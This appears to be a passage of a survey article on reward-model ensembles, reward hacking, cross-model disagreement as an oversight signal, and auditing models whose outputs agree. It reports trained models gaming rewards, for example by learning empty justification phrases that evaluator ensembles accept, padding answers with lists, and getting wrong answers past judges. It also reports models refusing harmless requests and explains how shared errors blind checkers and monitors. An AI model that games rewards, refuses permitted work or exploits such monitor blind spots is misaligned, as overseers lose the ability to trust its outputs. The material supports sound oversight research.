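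The evaluator may have given scores that were too high, because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. A separate language model that was not trained on those data detected more reward hacking. On the factual news summaries, ensembles helped little, and the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well.

### Hacks that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the trained models' responses that ensembles did not prevent:

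- About 8% of assistant replies in the preference data contained lists, whether or not people had preferred the reply. After training against the ensemble, the share was about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter when the reward was for factual consistency.
- Those summaries also left out more of the numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong.

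In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change. The preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both. The researchers suggest that reward models can disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, yet extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

An auditor can look for such changes without a reward model by comparing the length, format and level of detail of the trained model's responses with those of the responses in the preference data. This only works for properties that someone thinks to measure.

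### Three reward models and three responses

In *Helping or Herding?*, only some reward models gave a high score to an off-topic reply, but all of them gave a high score to a long, unhelpful one. The table below illustrates both cases with invented scores. Only the first response in the table is good.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
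| Short correct answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Off-topic answer | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.28 |
| Long list that avoids the question | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.84 |

If the language model writes only the first two responses, the mean of the reward models' scores favors the off-topic answer because Model 1 overrates it so much. The minimum score and the mean minus the standard deviation both favor the correct answer.

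If the list is also a candidate, all three rules pick it. Every model scores it above the correct answer, so taking the minimum doesn't help. The models' scores for the list barely differ, so subtracting the standard deviation hardly lowers its score.

Using the minimum can also reject a good response because one model scores it too low. An excellent answer with scores of 3.0, 3.0 and 0.5 would lose to the short correct answer under the minimum but win under the mean. This may be why the minimum did not beat the mean in the experiments with the largest reward models.

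### When does averaging work?

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove when adding reward models helps. They start from the known solution to the reinforcement learning problem. If π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving response *y*, and λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives it a probability proportional to

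π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/λ).

If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the trained model's odds of giving that response over a correctly scored one are too high by a factor of e^(1/λ). That factor is about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1, so when the penalty is weak, a small scoring error can change behaviour a lot.

Suppose a developer draws *n* reward models independently from some process, such as repeated training runs, and averages their scores. As *n* grows, the average approaches the mean score over infinitely many draws. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true quality of responses from a model trained on the average approaches what training on that mean score would give. Their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving the bound takes four times as many reward models.

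If the process is unbiased, meaning that its mean score equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble gives the same result as training on the true reward. But if every run tends to overrate lists by one point, the average does too, and the factor of 7 or 22,000 remains no matter how many models the developer adds. The theorem assumes bounded scores and ideal training, and the researchers did not run experiments with ensembles.

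Whether an error counts as bias depends on what varies between the ensemble's members. If all the reward models share one pretrained model, its quirks affect every score, and averaging preserves them. If the pretraining seeds differ, quirks due to the seed can cancel out, but errors due to the preference data remain. This is consistent with the 2023 experiments, in which pretraining ensembles had an advantage.

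#### Partly shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a finite ensemble helps when errors are partly shared. If each of *J* models has error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ² [ 1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J* ].

With ρ = 0.5, four models reduce the variance as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and adding more models can never reduce it further than two independent ones would. An auditor can't identify the shared part of the error from the models' scores alone. If all the models rate one response a point higher than another, it might really be a point better, or they might all be overrating it.

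One test used five reward models from three families to score answers to school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an ensemble picked one. On 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest mean score across all five models gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with an average of about 7% for a single reward model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so the ensemble missed most of the available gain. None of five other rules for choosing an answer did detectably better than the mean. In a separate test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

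### Different families and different data

Reward models built on different language models have some different biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". A difference of this kind persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings.

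Shared preference data can also make reward models more alike. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examines how adding short prefixes changes models' preferences. Different base models reacted differently to the prefixes before training, but similarly after training on the same preference data. Some preferences seem to come from the data and others from the base model. An ensemble that mixes model families could average out biases from the base models, but not those from the shared data.

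Some ensembles with more varied members have done better. In *BaseReward* (2025), adding a reward model with a different base model and training data raised an ensemble's average score on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. The test used fixed responses, which nobody had optimised against the ensemble.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble as the training reward in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. They trained several copies of one language model on different sets of questions and rewarded answers that the copies tended to agree on. This did 6.2% better than the best method in which a single model rewards itself, and came within 3.6% of training on verified answers. The method also changed how training selected and weighted answers, so the ensemble may not account for the whole gain.

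Mixing model families has not prevented reward hacking under longer or more direct optimisation. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked four language models from different families whether a mathematical answer was correct, and used their average confidence in "yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. The trained model had learned to use empty phrases of justification that most of the evaluators accepted.

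The minimum rule did no better in Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Zhou trained a model on school mathematics and accepted an answer only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

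These experiments show that mixing model families is not enough to stop reward hacking. They do not measure how much mixing adds to the benefit of different pretraining seeds, because they do not compare single-family and mixed-family ensembles of the same size under the same optimisation.

Even rewards of different kinds can fail to penalize the same flaws. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator with a reward that combined a model of human preferences and an object detector. The generator still produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. On 202 pairs of images in which only one had such flaws, the preference model scored the clean image higher in just 108, and the detector gave both images the same score in 143.

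Reward models can also share a bias because they are given the same instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests models trained to satisfy a rubric, a written list of criteria. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Using a more varied panel of judges would not correct an omission in a rubric they all use.

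#### Adding information that the members lack

A signal without the shared error can help more than another similar reward model. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to develop a reward that detects distortions. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to the other two rewards raised the generated images' realism score from 0.48 to 0.58, although their aesthetic score fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

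Rentschler and Roberts gave an evaluator the correct answer to a small share of the training questions. The late collapse disappeared when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the questions, and accuracy declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

Zhou got a similar benefit without supplying any answers. A judge told to recompute the solution before giving a verdict still accepted 72% of wrong answers. The same judge, which could solve 93% of the problems itself, accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown. On programming tasks, the same requirement made a weaker judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

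## What does disagreement between models tell an overseer, and what does agreement hide?

An overseer is a person or system that checks a model's outputs while the model is in use, usually without knowing the correct answers. One easy check is to ask a second model the same question. If the question has one right answer and the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may both be right or share a mistake.

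### Surprise as an alarm

A model that is confident and wrong gives no sign of trouble in its own confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, look for such errors by measuring how much an answer surprises another model, the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the answer in one pass and writes nothing. At each position it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the answer has *T* tokens, and the verifier gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), the cross-model perplexity is

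exp[ −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*t*) ].

For a one-token answer, the cross-model perplexity is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier gave the token. It is about 1.1 if *p* is 90% and 100 if *p* is 1%. The same pass yields the cross-model entropy, which is the verifier's average uncertainty about the next token, regardless of which token the answer contains.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the chance, averaged over pairs of models, that a wrong answer gets a higher value than a right one. Guessing would give 0.5.

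| Benchmark | Answering model's own entropy | Better cross-model measure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 0.595 | 0.727 (perplexity) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.584 | 0.623 (perplexity) |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 0.732 | 0.743 (entropy) |
| TriviaQA without a source text | 0.779 | 0.750 (perplexity) |

The gain is large only on MMLU. On trivia without a source text, the model's own uncertainty was the better guide.

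A verifier that answers the question itself can do much better. On GSM8K, checking whether the two models' answers matched scored 0.898, against 0.623 for perplexity. This takes more compute, because the verifier has to write out a solution. On MMLU the two methods were nearly equal (0.756 and 0.749 on the pairs compared), presumably because giving the chosen option a low probability is almost the same as choosing another.

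A verifier's perplexity can fail to flag an error that the verifier would also make. With Qwen-7B as the verifier for Mistral-7B's trivia answers, perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Perplexity can also wrongly flag a correct answer that is worded unusually. All these models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and Gorbett and Jana did not test a verifier weaker than the model it checks.

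### When the instructions are at fault

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer, so models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Developers set out how a model should behave in a written specification, with principles such as "assume best intentions". *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic's fellows programme, used disagreement between models to look for contradictions and gaps in these specifications.

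The study started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. It drew 150,000 random pairs and used language models to write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After filtering, more than 300,000 distinct scenarios remained.

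Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude Opus 4 then scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores on one value or the other, whichever is larger. If six models scored 1 and six scored 5 on a value, its standard deviation would be 2. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and the models diverged widely on more than 70,000.

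To connect disagreement with flaws in a specification, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. All five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. One scenario involved a request for information that could be dangerous but also useful for legitimate research. Giving the information broke a safety principle, and refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions. In another scenario, about charging different prices in rich and poor regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed profit. The judges found that both broke the rule to take an objective point of view. The specification does not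 define that point of view precisely enough to settle the matter.

But every model failed in 9.7% of these scenarios, so at least one passed in about nine in ten. High disagreement shows a developer where to look for a contradiction but doesn't establish that one exists. The judges also disagreed about how to read the rules, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 accepted a response that left both out because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because the omission was misleading. Zhang and colleagues add that the models also differ in their pretraining data and training methods, so gaps in the specification may not be the only cause of disagreement.

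When one model disagrees with nearly all the others, the problem is more likely to lie in that model than in the instructions. Grok 4 was most often the outlier, partly because it granted requests that other models treated as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the second most frequent outlier, partly because it refused harmless requests.

A search for disagreement misses any violation that all the models commit. The five OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under OpenAI's specification, they should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and a similar example in it, about a tobacco company, shows that the model should comply. The refusals went against the specification, whether or not they were right, but comparing the models' responses would not have revealed this.

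### Estimating accuracy without labels

Besides pointing to cases worth checking, disagreement can give an estimate of how often a model is wrong, without any labels. Two models that each have an error rate *e* can disagree on anything from none of the cases to a share of 2*e*. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two training runs of the same network tend to disagree at a rate close to *e*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. Networks with different starting values had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. Networks trained on different images had an error of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

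They also prove when the two rates must be equal. Imagine training the network a great many times, and take all the cases on which a share *q* of the runs answer "yes". Suppose the runs are calibrated as a group, which means that the correct answer is "yes" in a share *q* of those cases. Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one says "yes" and the other "no", which happens with probability

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

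A single run is wrong if it outputs "yes" and the label is "no", or the reverse. The probability of this is 2*q*(1 − *q*), the same as the probability that two runs disagree. If 80% of the runs output "yes", for example, both probabilities are 32%. Since they are equal for every *q*, the error and disagreement rates are also equal over the whole test set. In effect, the correct label behaves like the answer of one more run.

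#### When every run makes the same mistake

The proof depends on calibration, which fails when runs share errors. In the toy case, suppose colour matches shape only half the time and the label still follows shape. The table shows the average disagreement between two runs and their average error for three possible training procedures.

| What the runs learn | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All learn shape | 0% | 10% |
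| All learn colour | 0% | 50% |
| Half learn shape, half learn colour | 25% | 30% |

Disagreement gives a fair idea of the error when different runs learn different cues. If every run learns colour, the runs agree on every image but are right only half the time. An overseer who assumed that disagreement was calibrated to error would then conclude that the model was perfect. This can realistically happen because simplicity bias can lead every run to the same shortcut.

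Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. Checking that the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels, and with labels one could measure the error directly. They also found that calibration gets worse as the runs disagree more, which is when an overseer most needs the estimate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the check requires labels, but argue that one can probably assume calibration on data from the same source as the training data.

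Disagreement can understate error even when the training and test data come from the same distribution. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, sorted unaltered CIFAR-10 images by how blue they were, split them into five equal groups, and trained and tested networks within each group. On ordinary CIFAR-10, error was 19% and disagreement was 15%. In the middle group, error was 41% and disagreement was 31%, a gap of ten points.

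#### Agreement-on-the-line

Another method uses many different networks and doesn't assume calibration. Earlier research had found that on many distribution shifts, if you plot many models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the old data, on a suitable scale, the points fall almost exactly on a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when this happens, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree on the old and new data fall on nearly the same line.

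This is useful because agreement needs no labels. An overseer measures how often each pair of networks agrees on the old data and on the new data, and fits the line

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + *b*,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. The overseer then puts a network's known accuracy on the old data into the same equation to predict its accuracy on the new data. For CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, the agreement line had *a* = 0.857 and *b* = −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore get 88.6% on the new photographs. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87.9%.

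A refined version of the method had an average error of at most about two percentage points on seven of the eight shifts where the plotted points fell on a line, and 3.9 on the eighth. On the tissue images from new hospitals in Camelyon17, and on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the plotted points were scattered and the average error was about five percentage points. An overseer can see this scatter without labels and take it as a warning of larger errors, whereas comparing two runs gives no such warning.

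The warning sign has appeared consistently in experiments, but it is not guaranteed. Suppose all the networks classify by colour, each with a few random mistakes of its own. If the relationship between colour and shape changed, the networks would still agree as often as before. The agreement points would lie neatly on a line, and the method would predict unchanged accuracy, but the real accuracy would fall from about 90% to 50%. Baek and colleagues did not find a case like this among more than 20 shifts, but their networks varied widely in design and quality, so an overseer with several copies of one model has less protection against this failure.

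### False agreement

When models share mistakes, accuracy estimates go wrong, and so does any check in which one model reviews another. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) calculate how often the simplest version of such a check fails, where two models each judge whether a claim is true. False agreement occurs when both accept the same false claim, so neither flags it.

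Consider only false claims, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares that the two models wrongly accept. Write *E*₁ = 1 when the first model makes this error and 0 when it does not, and *E*₂ likewise. Both models err when the product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1, so the rate of false agreement is the average of that product. By definition, the covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is the false-agreement rate minus *p*₁*p*₂. It also equals their correlation ρ times their standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore,

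false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ].

False agreement cannot exceed the smaller of the two models' error rates. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. The last column of the table assumes that half of all claims are true and that both models accept every true claim.

| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Share of the better model's errors exposed by disagreement | Share of jointly accepted claims that are false |
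|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 2.4% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% | 4.8% |

With the two models' error rates held fixed, the second opinion can remove nine tenths of the undetected errors or none of them. In the bottom row, 4.8% of the claims both models accept are false, the same as for the better model alone.

The formula also shows that greater accuracy reduces false agreement. If the correlation is 0.3, halving it would reduce false agreement from 2.5% to 1.5%. Halving both error rates instead would reduce false agreement to 1.1%.

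#### Does a different family help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of claims. They took each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to the answer "yes" and from a linear probe they trained to tell true claims from false ones.

Probes led to less false agreement than outputs, 9.1% of false claims compared with 13.3%, after an adjustment so that both called equally many claims true. Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy. The *p*₁*p*₂ part of the formula fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation barely moved, from 4.0% to 3.7%. (The probes had the advantage of training on labelled claims.)

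Models from different families made somewhat different mistakes, as many people expect, but they falsely agreed about as often as models from the same family. With one type of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

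One reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. Another is that two of the families had a single, less accurate model each, which could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without those two models, the error rates were about equal, and pairing across families reduced false agreement by about one point with one type of probe and not at all with the other. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an overseer who chooses a second model by developer ignores most of what affects it.

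#### A minimum that needs no labels

The formula requires labelled claims, which an overseer seldom has when the models are in use. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that models share some errors. Take two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, because false agreement cannot be lower.

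Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of these, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while false agreement is 10%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so without the label they look the same as those of a model that got the pair right.

The share of false agreement that the floor reveals depends on the models. With the models' plain outputs, it revealed 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, largely because the models answered "yes" too readily and therefore often contradicted themselves. Adjusting for this bias lowered the range to 30% to 78%. Probes trained on both claims of each pair contradicted themselves less, and on three of the four datasets with such pairs, the floor revealed only 5% to 39% of their shared errors. Training a model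 to be consistent can therefore lower the floor without removing the errors.

On those three datasets, a typical pair of models was wrong in 8% to 37% of the cases where their adjusted outputs accepted the same claim. The floor could prove an error rate of at least 2% to 11% in those cases. There is no comparable way to prove a maximum, because if both models accept one claim and reject its opposite, their answers would be the same whichever claim was true.

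An overseer can still choose which agreed claims to review. One score that needs no further labels ranks them by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting the claim. Of the top-ranked tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. Reading the models more accurately worked better than any comparison between them. A detector trained to recognise shared errors did no better with both models' activations than with those of the better single model, and probes trained simply to tell truth from falsehood beat both versions.

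### Nine judges and two votes

Adding more models may not solve the problem, even though nine judges are less likely to share a mistake than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much nine judges from seven model families add, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the most common choice among 100 people.

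If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is

*k* / [ 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ ].

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. It comes from the same variance formula that applies to ensembles of reward models. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

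| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

An overseer would need labels to know which judge is best, so the last column usually isn't an option. Even with labels, weighting each judge by its known accuracy raised the first majority score only to 72.2%. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.93. The three most similar pairs were all made up of judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar (0.60). Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

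Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. On the first task, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with 37% of the items on which any judge dissented. If the judges had made their errors independently, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Two independent judges of average accuracy who agreed would be wrong about 10% of the time, if their errors were spread evenly over the two wrong answers. So on this task, agreement among all nine judges was about as reliable as agreement between two independent ones.

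The test makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and it is harsh to call an answer an error if 45 of 100 people chose it. On the 179 items where at least 80 people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which is a little better but still far from nine. People's errors are also correlated, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have had between four and six effective votes on the sentence and explanation tasks, which is a fairer comparison than nine.

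The panel's models are from 2024 and 2025, but newer models don't look more independent. By the same formula, the three leading 2026 models that Hossain and colleagues tested on RewardBench together amount to about 1.4 effective votes.

### Different evidence and different errors

An overseer can choose a checker that relies on different evidence and still get one that makes the same errors as the model it checks. Suppose the colour rule checks the shape rule. On the original red circles and blue squares, both rules make the same mistakes, so the check never reveals one.

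When colour matches shape only half the time, the shape rule errs on 100 of 1,000 images. The colour rule disagrees with it on 50 of those, so the check now exposes half the errors. But the colour rule also disagrees on 450 images that the shape rule got right. Nine in ten disagreements are false alarms because the colour rule is only 50% accurate. Different evidence helps an overseer only if it makes the models' errors differ on the cases being checked, and only if the checker is accurate enough for its disagreements to be worth reviewing.

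Real networks show a similar but looser connection. Jiang, Baek and Kolter compared 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by the features in their last layers, defining features as the main patterns of activity across images. Pairs that shared many features always shared many errors, but pairs that shared few varied widely, and some made nearly as many of the same mistakes. So an overseer who finds that two models use the same features should expect them to fail together, but can't assume that models with different features will fail separately.

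An overseer has to measure the overlap on labelled cases from the setting where the check will run, and this takes many labels. If the true rate of false agreement is 2.5%, a sample of 400 false claims will contain about ten that both models accept, and the 95% margin of error will be about 1.5 percentage points. That is enough to tell a useful second opinion from a worthless one when the better model's error rate is 5%, but not to choose between two checkers that are almost equally good.

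Without such a sample, disagreement deserves more trust than agreement. On a question with one right answer, disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong, however correlated their errors are. The weight of an agreement depends on that correlation, which can't be determined from the answers alone. With two models at 10% and 5% error, the correlation alone can change the risk of an undetected mistake tenfold.

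## What can an auditor do when the models agree on every available case?

Suppose two models give identical outputs on all the data an auditor has, but only one of them does so for the intended reason. The shape rule and the colour rule agree in this way when every image is a red circle or a blue square. The auditor can't find out which model is which by comparing their outputs on this data. The auditor can create new cases on which the models differ, or look inside the models to see how they reach their outputs.

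### Why more of the same data cannot help

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that a larger sample from the same source cannot settle the matter. Take two hypotheses about how a model works that both fit the data perfectly, and let *D* be the share of interventions, such as recolouring a circle, on which they predict different outputs. An auditor studies the data and reports a hypothesis. Let *e*₁ be the share of interventions on which the report is wrong if the first hypothesis is true, and *e*₂ the share if the second is true. The data look the same either way, so the auditor reports the same thing either way. Wherever the two hypotheses differ, the report must contradict at least one of them, so

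*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *D*,

and the larger of the two errors is at least *D*/2.

In an equal mix of red circles, blue circles, red squares and blue squares, the shape rule and the colour rule differ on half the images. Any rule the auditor reports will therefore be wrong on at least 25% of images if the less favourable hypothesis is true. This bound depends on which combinations of shape and colour have occurred, not on the number of images, so adding more red circles would not change it, although adding a single blue circle could.

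Khanzadeh and colleagues show this with images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer. It selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The label is "large" if the selected digit is 5 or more and "small" if it is not. Large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network can use hue instead of shape. The researchers trained ordinary convolutional networks on these images, then changed one digit at a time by recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The table gives the networks' error rates on the edited images, with the correct answer determined by the digits' shapes.

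| Training images | Hue always matches size | 1% of digits have a random hue | 10% of digits have a random hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26.4% | 26.3% | 25.5% |
| 3,000 | 26.3% | 25.5% | 16.1% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

When hue always matched size, 200 times as much data made no difference. Labels based on hue differ from labels based on shape on 26.6% of these edits, so the networks had evidently learned to use hue. With 60,000 training images, they made no errors on held-out images of the original kind, while the networks in the last column got 0.4% wrong, so an auditor who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked a network that relied on hue.

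### Choosing the next case

Since more observation cannot help, Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing interventions:

1. List all the hypotheses about the model that fit the data.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two of them predict different outputs, where the cost measures how far the edit departs from the original input.
3. Run the model on the edited input and discard every hypothesis that predicted the wrong output.
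4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates any of the remaining hypotheses.

Nobody has to supply correct labels. The auditor wants to know what the model does, and can find out by running it. (Deciding whether the model does the right thing still takes someone who knows the task.)

In the toy case, four rules fit the original images, and two new images are enough to tell them apart.

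| Rule for answering "yes" | Blue circle | Red square |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Yes | No |
| Red | No | Yes |
| Red and circle | No | No |
| Red or circle | Yes | Yes |

If the model answers "yes" to the blue circle, only the first and last rules remain, and its answer to the red square shows which one it follows. No procedure could always identify the rule from fewer than two answers, because one yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish four rules.

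When the procedure stops, every remaining hypothesis is guaranteed to predict the model's output correctly on every allowed intervention within the cost limit, including those nobody has run. The auditor never discards the true hypothesis, because its predictions are always correct. The remaining hypotheses all make the same predictions within the limit, and the true one is among them, so those predictions are correct. The auditor can check that the remaining hypotheses agree without knowing which one is true.

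The argument fails if the true hypothesis was never on the list. Suppose all the circles in the collection are bigger than the squares, and the model answers "yes" to big objects. The auditor has listed only the four rules above. The model answers "yes" to a big blue circle and "no" to a small red square, so only the circle rule remains and the procedure stops. A big square would expose the mistake, but the auditor has no reason to try one, because no remaining hypotheses disagree about it.

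#### The digit audit

Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 18 networks with 10 images each. They built the networks with a separate component for each digit, ending in a single unit that carried the component's output. The hypotheses differed in how each unit's value depended on the digit's shape and hue. Changing a hue all the way from green to red counted as a change of size 1, as did swapping a digit.

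A cost limit of 0.5 allowed about 212 interventions per image. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 to certify the network's output on all of them to within 0.05 in probability. Random tests with the same stopping rule had about eight times the total cost. The researchers then checked the certificates by running every allowed intervention. The certificate held in all 1,728 runs where the true hypothesis was on the list. The true hypothesis was missing from the list for 4% of the images, and 12% of the certificates for those images were wrong.

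Three of the networks had a hidden bypass: a second component read the pointer and selected the digit, so the pointer's unit had no effect on the output. Certificates that covered only changes to the image were still correct. But when the auditor could also set the unit's value, and the cost limit was 1, 97% of the certificates were wrong. Every hypothesis assumed that the unit affected the output, so the procedure never tested whether it did, and its results showed no sign of a problem.

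A remedy is to follow the procedure with some random interventions, including ones on which all the hypotheses agree. Twenty of these exposed 69% of the false certificates. If the remaining hypotheses are wrong on a share ρ of interventions, then

ln(1/β) / ρ

random tests are enough to reveal an error with probability at least 1 − β. For 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 30 tests if the hypotheses are wrong on 10% of interventions, and about 300 if they are wrong on 1%.

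These networks were unusually easy to audit because the researchers knew what each unit was for. In an ordinary network, information about one digit may be spread over many units, and the auditor would first have to work out which ones. Each certificate also covers only edits to a single image.

#### When nobody has a list of hypotheses

An auditor with two trained models can search for inputs on which they clearly disagree, called controversial stimuli, without first guessing what evidence the models use. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes how to make such an image by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step until the models disagree. The search needs no correct label. People look at the image afterwards, and their answers show which model is closer to human judgement.

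*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) uses faces chosen to make models disagree to compare six networks with the same architecture but different training tasks or data. The networks had to predict how different two faces would look to people. One network matched people's judgements significantly better than the other five, and did so again on a second set. That network had learned to recover the settings of the graphics program that generated each face.

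The method finds a disagreement but not its cause, so an auditor would need further edits to tell whether the networks use different cues. Diverse heads like those DivDis trains can also supply rival hypotheses, but again only for cues that the training happens to find.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A separating case is less useful if people cannot tell which model handled it correctly. For example, suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another labels them by whether well-informed people believe them. The two agree on every statement that people can check. Where they disagree, people cannot rely on their own judgement to tell which is right.

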